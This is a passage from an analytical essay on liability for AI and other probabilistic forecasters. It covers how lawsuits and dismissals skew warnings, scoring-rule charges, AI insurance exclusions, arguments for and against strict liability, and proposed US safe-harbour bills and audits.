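A family like Escarramán's would also find it hard to sue the UK police in negligence, whether or not software was involved. In *Michael v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman rang the emergency number to report that her former partner had threatened to kill her. The threat was left out when one force passed the call to another, which gave it a lower priority, and he killed her before officers arrived. The UK Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the police had owed her no duty of care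 in negligence. It allowed a human rights claim to continue, for which the family had to show that the police knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to her life. A low risk score would help the police defend such a claim, unless the family could show, as in Spain, that the officers had information that should have made them doubt the score.

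## How the threat of lawsuits changes forecasts

A developer that may have to pay for wrong forecasts can reduce that risk by forecasting better or by warning more often. Warning more often is cheaper because a needless evacuation, unlike a missed flood, usually leaves no injured people to sue.

### Why a liable forecaster warns too often

Suppose the developer of the campsite's flood tool decides each night whether to send a warning. It pays L if a flood comes without one, and F if it sends one and the river stays low. F may be little more than the cost of an irritated customer. If the chance of a flood is p, silence costs p × L on average and a warning costs (1 − p) × F. The warning is cheaper when

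p × L > (1 − p) × F, or p > F/(F + L)

If a missed flood costs the developer 99 times as much as a false alarm, the developer warns at any risk above 1%. The operator, who pays 20,000 euros to evacuate and would lose 200,000 in a flood without evacuating, wants a warning only above 10%.

Suppose that over 1,000 nights, the chance of a flood is 0.5% on 600 nights, 5% on 300 and 20% on 100. About 38 floods occur. The developer warns on the 400 nights when the chance is at least 5%, but the operator wants warnings only on the 100 nights when it is 20%.

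| What the operator does | Evacuations | Floods with the site occupied | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evacuates above 10%, using accurate probabilities | 100 | 18 | €5.6 million |
| Obeys all the developer's warnings | 400 | 3 | €8.6 million |
| Ignores all the developer's warnings | 0 | 38 | €7.6 million |

Floods follow only 35 of the 400 warnings, or about 9%. That is below the operator's threshold, so ignoring every warning costs less than obeying every one. The operator therefore stays even on the 100 nights when it should leave. A developer can create the same problem in a tool that shows percentages if it protects itself by showing 12% when its model gives 5%.

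Negligence law avoids this problem in theory, since a careful forecaster owes nothing for a miss, but a careful developer may still expect to lose some cases because of outcome bias. If a missed flood leads to a claim for €1 million and the developer expects to lose one such claim in ten, L is €100,000 before legal costs. With F at €1,000, the developer again warns when the chance of a flood reaches about 1%.

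Making the developer pay for false alarms too could correct the bias. If it owed €20,000 for a needless evacuation and €180,000 for a missed flood (the operator's loss minus the saved cost of evacuating), its threshold for warning would be exactly 10%. But operators would have to file a claim after every needless evacuation, and 10% would still be too high for a nursing home that should evacuate at 2%.

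### Vaguer forecasts, or none

A developer can also word its forecasts so that they are harder to challenge in court. "Flooding is possible tonight" is true whether the chance is 1% or 60%. A range of "1% to 40%" is almost as safe for the developer, but it doesn't help the operator decide because the operator's threshold falls within it. Disclaimers are easy to add, although they failed to protect S&P in Australia.

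The remaining option is to stop forecasting, as rating agencies did in 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis, made them liable as experts for misstatements in the documents that companies file when selling securities. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) explains that the agencies refused to let issuers put ratings in those documents. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the rule for structured products. It kept the rule for corporate bonds, but the agencies' refusal made it largely ineffective there. The publisher of a free flood map has even less reason than a rating agency to accept liability, because it earns nothing from the people who might sue.

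### Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank

The same Act made it easier for investors to sue over ratings in general, by requiring them to show only that an agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate reasonably. Dimitrov and colleagues tested the effect using 26,625 announcements about American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, about 70% of them from before the Act.

Dimitrov and colleagues counted a "false warning" whenever an agency rated a bond as junk and it did not default within a year. False warnings fell from 44.8% of announcements to 39.2% after the Dodd-Frank Act, but the economy was recovering and companies were healthier. After allowing for each company's finances and for market conditions, they found that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times higher under the Act. Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. The average fall in bond prices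 after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%.

The first result is weaker than it looks. A junk rating means a higher risk of default, and most junk bonds repay, so a junk bond that survives a year is poor evidence that its rating was wrong. Because defaults are rare, nearly every junk rating counts as a false warning under this definition, so the odds of the two should rise by similar amounts. But in a separate model from the same study, with somewhat different controls, the odds of a junk rating rose by a factor of only 1.19. The size of the effect evidently depends on the model. The study also could not have detected a drop in missed defaults within a year, because no investment-grade bond defaulted that quickly in either period.

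The fall in the market's reaction is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on how anyone defines a false warning. It fits the campsite example, in which extra warnings make every warning less informative. But lawsuits may not be the only cause. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three large agencies, had little business and its rivals had the most reputation to protect. After 2008, those rivals had good reason to protect their reputations regardless of what Congress did.

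Other studies are more favourable to regulation. *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act* (Ahmed, Wang and Xu, 2024) found that companies' financial fundamentals explained ratings better after the Act, which is consistent with agencies relying more on figures they could verify. The agencies may have been working more carefully, or making fewer judgements that would be hard to defend in court. Dimitrov and colleagues also cite research showing that ratings became more accurate, and downgrades more timely, after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the Enron scandal.

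Excessive caution by credit rating agencies harms the companies they rate. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated firms, which had the most to lose from another downgrade, cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated firms.

### Rain, heart disease and earthquakes

Forecasters can overstate a risk even when they have little to fear from the courts. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts for 42 American locations with the weather that followed. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain later the same day, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. In 1999, five years before the data begin, the company had won a lawsuit brought by a drowned boater's family, so fear of lawsuits is unlikely to explain the overstatement.

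Bickel and Kim blame the software rather than a commercial motive, though one is easy to imagine because viewers resent unexpected rain more than unexpected sunshine. The channel's meteorologists changed a description, such as "partly cloudy", instead of editing the percentages directly, and a program then adjusted the percentages as little as possible to match. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated 5% and 20% as nearly equivalent.

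The bias may have shrunk since then. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, collected another two years of forecasts from November 2008 and found that rain followed about 17% of the channel's 20% forecasts in the south-eastern states. That figure covers forecasts one to nine days ahead, so it isn't directly comparable with the same-day figure.

Medicine offers better evidence about lawsuits, because American states changed their malpractice laws at different times. Defensive medicine means tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients and found that reforms directly limiting liability cut medical spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. In *Defensive Medicine: Evidence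 from Military Immunity* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty American soldiers, who cannot sue over negligent care in military hospitals, with their families, who can. They found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

Those results suggest that some of the extra care is wasted, but liability may still prevent some harm. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals became more common after states capped malpractice damages. The other studies may have missed such injuries, since many of them neither kill the patient nor involve the heart. The threat of lawsuits might likewise lead a developer of flood forecasts to repair its gauges sooner but also to send too many warnings.

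The evidence from Italy after the L'Aquila convictions is much weaker. In late January 2013, three months after the verdict, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake hit the Garfagnana area of Tuscany. When further tremors followed, the authorities advised residents to leave their homes for the night. Thousands did, but no destructive earthquake came that night. Fear of prosecution may have influenced the advice, but the memory of the 309 deaths at L'Aquila may have led officials to give it even without the convictions.

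### What false alarms cost

The campsite operator learns to ignore a tool that warns too often, but researchers long struggled to show that real people do the same. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004. Where a larger share of past warnings had been false, tornadoes killed and injured more people, other things being equal. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

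Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as the strength of the houses, that a regression cannot fully control for. In surveys, residents' impressions of the false alarm rate don't match the actual rate in their county, although the actual rate does help predict how they respond. So the mechanism is unclear, even if the effect is real.

This study does not show that weather services should warn less. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms lead to about as many deaths as longer warning times prevent, so the National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by trading longer warning times for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. A service that already balances the two may therefore do little harm by warning somewhat more than is ideal. A developer who warns at a 1% risk when users need warnings at 10% is much further from that balance.

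### When the penalty is for a false alarm

Employers can also punish forecasters, and not only for failing to predict an event. On 20 August 2006 a thunderstorm hit Budapest while about 1.2 million people were watching the national day fireworks. Gusts exceeded 120 km/h and five people died. *The tragical story of the August 20, 2006 severe thunderstorm in Budapest* (Sallai, 2007) reports that the Hungarian Meteorological Service had forecast the front days ahead. The city's mayor, quoted in HVG's *Storm in Budapest*, said that nobody would have died if the organisers had cancelled the fireworks after the service's warning at 8 p.m.

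On the same holiday in 2022, the service gave a 75% to 80% chance of rain or storms around the time of the fireworks. The government's task force postponed them seven hours before the start, and the evening stayed dry. Two days later the minister dismissed the head of the service, Kornélia Radics, and her deputy, Gyula Horváth. Euronews' *Hungary sacks weather chiefs after wrong forecast stops Budapest fireworks display* (2022) reported that the ministry gave no explanation, but pro-government media had spent the previous day attacking the forecast.

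A dry evening should follow about one in four or five such forecasts. If there had been a 10% chance before that evening that the service's methods were faulty, and a fault meant that the true chance of rain was only 50%, the dry evening would have raised the chance of a fault to about 20%. The leading European, American, German and French models had also predicted widespread rain, according to a meteorologist quoted in Telex's *Hungary's top weather experts fired after wrong forecast on national holiday* (2022). After 2006, a much lower probability would have justified moving a crowd of that size out of danger.

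Dismissals like these have the opposite effect to lawsuits, because they raise F and so discourage forecasters from issuing warnings. The next head of the service might report a 75% chance as 50% and hope that the organisers go ahead. Sixteen of the service's department heads said that pressure from the task force had already had "a major impact on the way we issued and communicated our forecasts". About a month later, Horváth returned as chief adviser and did virtually the same job as before, according to Telex's *Hungary's top meteorologist, dismissed after canceled fireworks called back* (2022).

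### Charging for the whole record

Both biases arise because the forecaster pays for one kind of error and not the other. A charge on every forecast, in proportion to its Brier score, avoids this. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of a flood is q and reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when p = q.

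If a forecaster must pay €10,000 times its Brier score, it pays least on average by reporting its actual estimate. A 5% forecast costs €9,025 if the river floods and €25 if it doesn't, or €475 on average when the true probability is 5%.

Adding such a charge to ordinary lawsuits would not be enough to keep forecasts accurate. Suppose the developer also owed €200,000 whenever a flood followed a forecast below 10%. On a night with a 5% flood risk, a developer that reported 5% would expect to owe €10,000 in liability. Reporting 10% instead would remove that liability and add only €25 to the expected charge. The charge has to replace liability for individual outcomes or be several hundred times larger.

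If these charges replaced damages, the injured camper would receive nothing. A regulator could pay the charges into a compensation fund, but the fund would need a rule for deciding which victims to pay.

A raw Brier charge also rewards developers for choosing easy cases. Where rain falls on 2% of days, a forecaster who always says 2% scores about 0.02. The Weather Channel's same-day forecasts scored 0.095, although they were 36% better than always giving the base rate for their locations. A fairer scheme charges only the difference between the developer's score and the score of a local base-rate forecast. The developer can't change the base rate through its forecasts, so it still pays least by reporting the risk it believes, and it gains nothing by moving to drier places. It can still avoid the rivers where its model has least skill, and those may be the ones where people most need a warning.

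The choice of formula matters for rare disasters, because a Brier charge barely penalises a forecaster for understating a small risk. A logarithmic penalty is based on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Both penalties are lowest on average when the forecaster reports its honest estimate, but the logarithmic one rises by about 25% on average if the forecaster reports a 1% risk as 0.1%. It becomes infinite if an event follows a forecast of 0%, which gives forecasters a strong reason not to tell people that there is no danger.

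Any such charge needs outcomes to compare with the forecasts. A river gauge records an outcome every night, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. A charge based only on the Brier score would also penalise the developer of a police risk score whenever the score rated an attack likely and protection then prevented it. QRISK3's forecasts take ten years to score in full, and doctors may be using a different model by then.

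### Insurance for forecasting errors in 2026

Insurance lets a developer pay a known premium instead of facing an uncertain court judgment. Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. Insurers became nervous because one miscalibrated system can repeat its error thousands of times before anyone notices, as the flood tool with 90 victims did, and because they have little history of losses from which to set a price (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, names very large losses and unequal information among the main obstacles to insuring generative AI.

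In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. The definition covers models that are trained on data and have "the ability to create content or responses" (quoted in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). An insurer could argue that "5%" is a response to the operator's query. The operator could answer that a flood model that outputs one number is not generative AI in the ordinary sense, and that every example in the definition is a kind of content, such as text or video. The operator has the better argument, but in July 2026 Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* reported that no leading case had yet shown how courts would read the exclusions, and that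 nobody knew how many insurers would adopt them.

The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for professional liability (errors and omissions) policies that applies to any use or development of AI, which would almost certainly include a machine-learning risk score. According to Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies by November, and most customers had not checked their policies.

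Doctors' insurance cover for claims involving AI varies. The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that it had no AI exclusion and would defend a doctor if AI played a part in a claim. But EPIC Brokers (2026) reported that a handful of insurers had begun to exclude unregulated AI, including some tools that support clinical decisions.

Other insurers sell cover for the forecasting errors themselves. Munich Re has done so since 2018, and in 2026 it joined Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer, to offer up to €15 million of cover. The policy pays when a model misses an accuracy target the developer guaranteed to its customer, such as detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions (The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*). According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the premium depends on the model's past performance, and its policies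 pay even if no one is legally liable. One Munich Re customer has cover for prediction errors in its loan-risk model and for drift in the model's calibration over time.

This kind of policy works much like a charge on the whole record. Suppose it pays €1 million if more than 8 floods follow the next 100 forecasts of 5%. If the true risk is 5%, bad luck would push the count above 8 about 6% of the time, so the expected payout is about €60,000. If the true risk is 10%, the chance rises to 68% and the expected payout to €680,000. An insurer with good historical data would charge the developer of the inaccurate tool about ten times as much, which gives that developer a reason to fix it. These figures assume that the floods are independent, and an insurer would have to charge more where one storm could cause many of them.

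A badly chosen target brings back the incentive to over-warn. A tool can meet a target of catching 98% of frauds by flagging every transaction, or 98% of floods by warning every night. The guarantee therefore also needs a limit on false alarms, or a target such as the Brier score that penalises both false alarms and missed events.

Performance cover normally pays the developer's customer, not the camper. Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* notes that negligent deployment is still left to ordinary professional policies. If the developer's professional policy has an AI exclusion and the developer has few assets, a camper who wins in court may collect very little.

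## The argument for exempting calibrated forecasts, premise by premise

If the threat of lawsuits makes forecasts worse, one answer is to exempt good forecasters from liability. The most persuasive version of this proposal covers developers whose probabilities are well calibrated:

1. An event does not show that a calibrated probability was false.
2. Liability should attach only to a fault.
3. A forecaster whose probabilities are calibrated has committed no fault.
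4. So a calibrated forecaster should not be liable when an unlikely event happens and harms someone.

If floods follow 5% of the forecasts in which a tool gives a 5% chance of flooding, its users know how much risk they are taking and can choose their own precautions. A court that makes the developer pay for those floods is in effect demanding a guarantee against flooding.

S&P made much the same complaint when investors sued over its ratings. Canada's Supreme Court stated the idea behind the second premise in 1966, when it held that an act "must be judged not by its consequences alone". The *Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2024) from the British Columbia Law Institute, a law reform body, quotes the passage. An essay in Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, comes close to the argument's conclusion, but for AI developers in general. It discusses a compromise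 that would give companies that meet industry best practices an "effective safe harbor from liability".

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the first premise is true. The flood at the campsite raised the probability that the tool was faulty from 10% to 31%, which is well short of proof. But that premise is only about what can be proved from the flood, and a claimant may have other evidence, such as the developer's logs and emails.

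### Calibrated but careless

The third premise is false, because a careless developer can still produce calibrated forecasts. Suppose the campsite's tool gives a 5% flood risk on each of 200 nights and 10 floods follow, as expected. The tool would be calibrated with or without an upstream gauge costing €2,000 a year, but the gauge would have separated those nights into 180 with a risk of about 1%, which had 2 of the floods, and 20 with a risk of 40%, which had the other 8.

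The operator evacuates at any risk above 10%. Without the gauge, the operator stays on all 200 nights and loses €2 million in ten floods. With it, the operator spends €400,000 evacuating on 20 nights and loses another €400,000 in the two floods that happen on other nights. Going without the gauge therefore saves the developer €2,000 a year but costs the operator an extra €1.2 million over the 200 nights.

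Judge Learned Hand gave a test for such omissions in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). Someone who skips a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This is the cost-loss rule applied to the developer's own decision. Leaving out the gauge was careless by this test because the gauge would have cost far less than the expected harm.

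Foster and Vohra proved that even an ignorant forecaster can achieve a good calibration record. Such a record can also hide poor forecasts for a subgroup or a misleading label. The British Columbia Law Institute lists practices expected of AI developers in policy documents from many countries. These include good data, independent validation, monitoring and updates. A calibration record is useful evidence of validation, but not of most of the other practices.

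Someone could repair the premise by replacing "calibrated" with "careful". A careful forecaster has committed no fault, but ordinary negligence law already protects careful forecasters, so the repaired argument no longer supports an exemption. Outcome bias and legal costs may still burden careful developers, but an exemption is worth having only if somebody else can identify those developers more reliably or more cheaply than a court can.

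### The case for liability without fault

The second premise excludes strict liability, which many lawyers and economists defend. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, so losses should usually fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer can add a gauge to its model far more easily than a camper can discover that one is missing.

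Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separated two decisions: how carefully to do something and how much of it to do. Under negligence law, drivers pay only for accidents they cause carelessly. This gives them a reason to drive carefully but not to drive less, because a careful driver pays nothing however often he drives. Strict liability makes drivers pay for every accident they cause, so they also have a reason to skip trips that are worth less than the risk they create.

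The law professor Gabriel Weil applies this reasoning to the most advanced AI systems. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares them to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. He points out that after a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worthwhile. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Strict liability also rewards developers for finding new safety methods, while negligence requires only well-established ones.

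Another argument for strict liability is that victims cannot prove carelessness when the relevant design and training decisions are hidden inside a few companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, makes this argument for its model bill, which would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems. The argument is weaker for a flood tool, because outsiders can compare the tool's published forecasts with what the river did.

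### Does a forecaster create the danger?

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the uncommonness requirement is a mistake. Even if courts dropped it, a claimant would still have to show that forecasting is dangerous, and a flood forecast does not cause the flood in the way that dynamite causes the explosion its owner pays for.

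A developer liable for damage that occurs despite accurate forecasts could also owe more than its tool saves. On the river in the earlier over-warning example, accurate probabilities save the operator €2 million over 1,000 nights, but 18 floods still hit an occupied site and do €3.6 million of damage.

A developer with paying customers could add the €3.6 million to its subscription price, and would then be selling flood insurance along with the forecast. But an operator who receives compensation for every flood has no reason to spend €20,000 on an evacuation, so the rule would have to deny compensation to operators who ignore a high forecast. The publisher of a free map has no subscription price to raise, so it would do better to take the map down. The operator would then lose the €2 million saving.

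In reply to a similar objection, Weil argues that governments should reward AI's wider benefits with grants or prizes instead of excusing the harm. That is a good answer when a company creates both the benefit and the harm. But the developer of a free flood map does not cause the flood, so it would be simpler for the state to pay the victims directly than to pay the developer to compensate them.

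The reply fails when a forecast replaces a precaution. If the operator used to evacuate after every heavy rain and stops doing so because the tool gives a 5% chance of flooding, the tool has exposed campers to floods they would otherwise have escaped. The case for strict liability is also stronger for a credit or insurance tool whose buyer profits from it while its errors harm the person it scores.

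### Why British Columbia's law reformers kept fault

The British Columbia Law Institute rejected strict liability for AI, although most responses to its consultation favoured it at least for high-risk systems. Its committee argued that developers who must pay however careful they are will have less incentive to improve. This is the weakest of its reasons, because a strictly liable developer still saves money by preventing injuries. Suppose each flood at the occupied campsite injures one camper, at a cost of €100,000. Over the 200 nights in the gauge example, the developer pays for ten injuries without the gauge and two with it, so installing it saves €800,000 in damages, and no court has to find out that the gauge was missing. One organisation made the general point in its response. The committee accepted it in part, but thought that the prospect of escaping liability altogether was a stronger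 motive.

Its practical reasons are stronger. Insurers may refuse to cover a risk that no amount of care can eliminate, or charge too much for it. Victims would then win judgments they could not collect, and only companies large enough to insure themselves would remain in the market. The committee also found no agreed definition of a "high-risk" system.

It recommended a negligence standard with some help for claimants. If an AI system's output caused harm and the system is too opaque for the victim to identify a particular mistake, a court could infer that carelessness caused the harm. The inference would not arise if the evidence showed reasonable care, or an explanation for the harm that is consistent with reasonable care. Chance is such an explanation when a flood follows a 5% forecast, but a developer would need a good forecasting record to make it convincing. Calibration therefore has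 a sensible role as evidence for the defence.

### Moral luck

Suppose two equally careful developers each forecast a 5% flood risk on the same night, for different rivers. One river floods and a camper breaks a leg. Most people will blame the developer who made that river's forecast, without considering the other developer.

The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in two 1976 papers. Nagel observed that we think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we blame a driver who neglected his brakes far more if a child runs into the road than if the road stays empty. Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander will not, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. Williams called this regret agent-regret.

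Some extra blame for the unlucky developer is reasonable at first, because a flood is evidence of a possible fault. Once an investigation shows that both developers took the same care, any remaining difference in blame is outcome bias. Like Williams's driver, the unlucky developer may still owe something, such as an investigation and a frank explanation, without having done wrong. Under strict liability, a developer would similarly have to pay without being accused of wrongdoing. Moral luck is therefore a stronger objection to imprisoning or disciplining an unlucky forecaster than to making one pay compensation.

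Under negligence, luck can also leave one of two equally careless developers owing €100,000 and the other nothing. Insurance removes much of that difference, because both pay premiums based on the same expected loss.

### Five rules for one flood

The campsite shows how the possible rules differ. The river floods after a 5% forecast, the operator loses €200,000 and a camper suffers an injury valued at €100,000. The operator was not careless, because the expected loss from staying, including the injury, was €15,000, less than the €20,000 cost of evacuating. In one version, 5% was the best estimate a careful developer could make. In the other, the developer had left out the cheap gauge, whose data would have raised the forecast to 40% and led the operator to evacuate. The table shows who bears the cost of the camper's injury.

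| Rule | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full immunity | Camper | Camper |
| Ordinary negligence | Camper | Developer |
| Safe harbour after an audit of calibration | Camper | Camper, unless the developer misled the auditor |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Developer's insurer | Developer's insurer |
| No-fault fund | Fund | Fund |

Full immunity is cheap and predictable, but it leaves the camper to bear the loss caused by the missing gauge. The main objection to immunity, made by a reader of the Hyperdimensional essay, is that contracts can divide losses between a developer and its customers, but an injured bystander has no contract. The operator could have bought property insurance or negotiated a guarantee, while the camper may not have known that the tool existed.

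Ordinary negligence is the only one of the five rules that reliably gives different results for the two developers, assuming the court recognises a duty to a camper who never saw the forecast and the camper can afford to prove fault.

Strict liability compensates the camper in both versions, but it tempts the developer to warn too often. The AI LEAD Act, the Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products, would let the operator ask to leave the lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Weil would require insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that no-fault liability generally complements insurers' control over their customers.

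Some disasters are too large for any insurer to cover, so Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. In his example, 100 people each suffer $100,000 of harm from an AI system whose use also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim would receive an extra $20 million. But the jury would have to estimate the 0.2% without a calibration record, because no such catastrophe has ever happened.

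**A no-fault fund** also pays in both versions, without a lawsuit. New Zealand has run one for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974, and in return it bars most claims for damages. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites a proposal for similar social insurance against injuries from AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) prefers private insurance, which already covers road accidents and medical bills, as a more efficient way to deal with unexpected losses. Either would help the camper even if there had been no forecast, which seems fair because the river did the damage. But a fund gives the careless developer no reason to buy the gauge unless the fund can recover money from careless developers or charge each developer according to its record.

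### Safe harbour bills

In 2025 and 2026, American legislators proposed several laws that would protect AI developers who meet set conditions. None is specifically about forecasts, but several could cover them.

Ohio's bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, is among the most detailed. The state's attorney general would license private auditors to verify that AI systems keep particular risks at an acceptable level. The developer of a verified system would be presumed not liable for injury and property damage from those risks. To overcome that presumption, a claimant would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, that the developer's misconduct caused the injury. The misconduct could be recklessness, misleading the auditor, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction the auditor had ordered. Ordinary carelessness does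 not count, so the camper would probably lose the case about the missing gauge if the auditor had not asked about the gauge.

The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would give developers immunity for errors when a licensed professional uses their tool to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the tool's performance figures, instructions and known limitations, and update them within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness. It could protect the developer of a sepsis tool that a doctor uses, in which case the patient would have to sue the doctor. It would not protect the developer of the campsite's flood tool, because the campsite's operator is not a licensed professional. The bill sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer that honestly published poor results could still qualify.

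California's SB 813 would have made certification a defence to injury and property claims unless the harm resulted from intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that its backers planned a revised version for 2026.

An Illinois bill came closest to full immunity, though only for disasters. SB 3444 would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met further conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The bill would protect developers only when the harm is most severe, which is hard to justify if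 liability is meant to make them weigh the risks they impose on others.

Other proposals in Congress would expand liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms. In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Progress has been slow, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

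### What an audit would have to check

A safe harbour for forecasts would need more than a good calibration figure, because the careless developer in the gauge example has one. The auditor would have to examine:

- the complete set of forecasts, each with proof that the developer made it before the outcome
- the Brier score, compared with always forecasting the local base rate
- calibration in groups that the auditor chose before seeing the results, such as campsites on tributaries
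- the most recent months, separately from the full record
- useful data that the developer could have added cheaply
- the cut-offs behind labels such as "low", compared with the thresholds of the people who read them

The Ohio bill could accommodate much of this list, since auditors must propose measurable outcomes, baselines and targets.

Developers should not choose and pay their own auditors, because that creates the conflict of interest seen in the credit rating cases. The Ohio bill requires auditors to be independent of the AI industry but leaves detailed rules on conflicts of interest to the attorney general. It would be safer for a regulator to assign the auditor and pay it from a levy on all developers.

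An auditor also needs protection from outcome bias. Under the Ohio bill, the attorney general must revoke an auditor's licence if a verified system causes a material harm of the type the auditor was meant to prevent, though the auditor may get a chance to correct the problem first. An auditor who approves a sound tool that gives 200 forecasts of 5% should expect about ten floods. If officials counted an injury in one of those floods as harm from the tool, the auditor could lose its licence despite doing good work, and cautious auditors would refuse to verify flood tools. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, has a better rule. It bases revocation on whether the models kept risk at an acceptable level, and spares an auditor that reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed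 to make.

Developers could still game the audit. Suppose a tool forecasts a 5% flood risk 200 times and 20 floods follow, twice the expected number, so its calibration error is 5 percentage points. If the developer adds 9,800 forecasts of 0% for rivers that never flood, the calibration error across all 10,000 forecasts falls to 0.1 points, although the campsite's forecasts are as bad as before. A developer could also test 20 versions on the same nights and submit the one that scored best by luck, or replace the model after the audit and keep the certificate.

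To prevent this, the auditor could score each river separately, require the developer to register one version in advance, and end the protection when the model changes substantially. Each safeguard makes the audit more expensive, and small rivers flood too rarely to produce a reliable score. A safe harbour will therefore work best for tools that make many forecasts whose outcomes can be observed quickly. For a tool with a short record, an auditor can check how the developer built and tested it, but a court would make largely the same inquiry in a negligence case.
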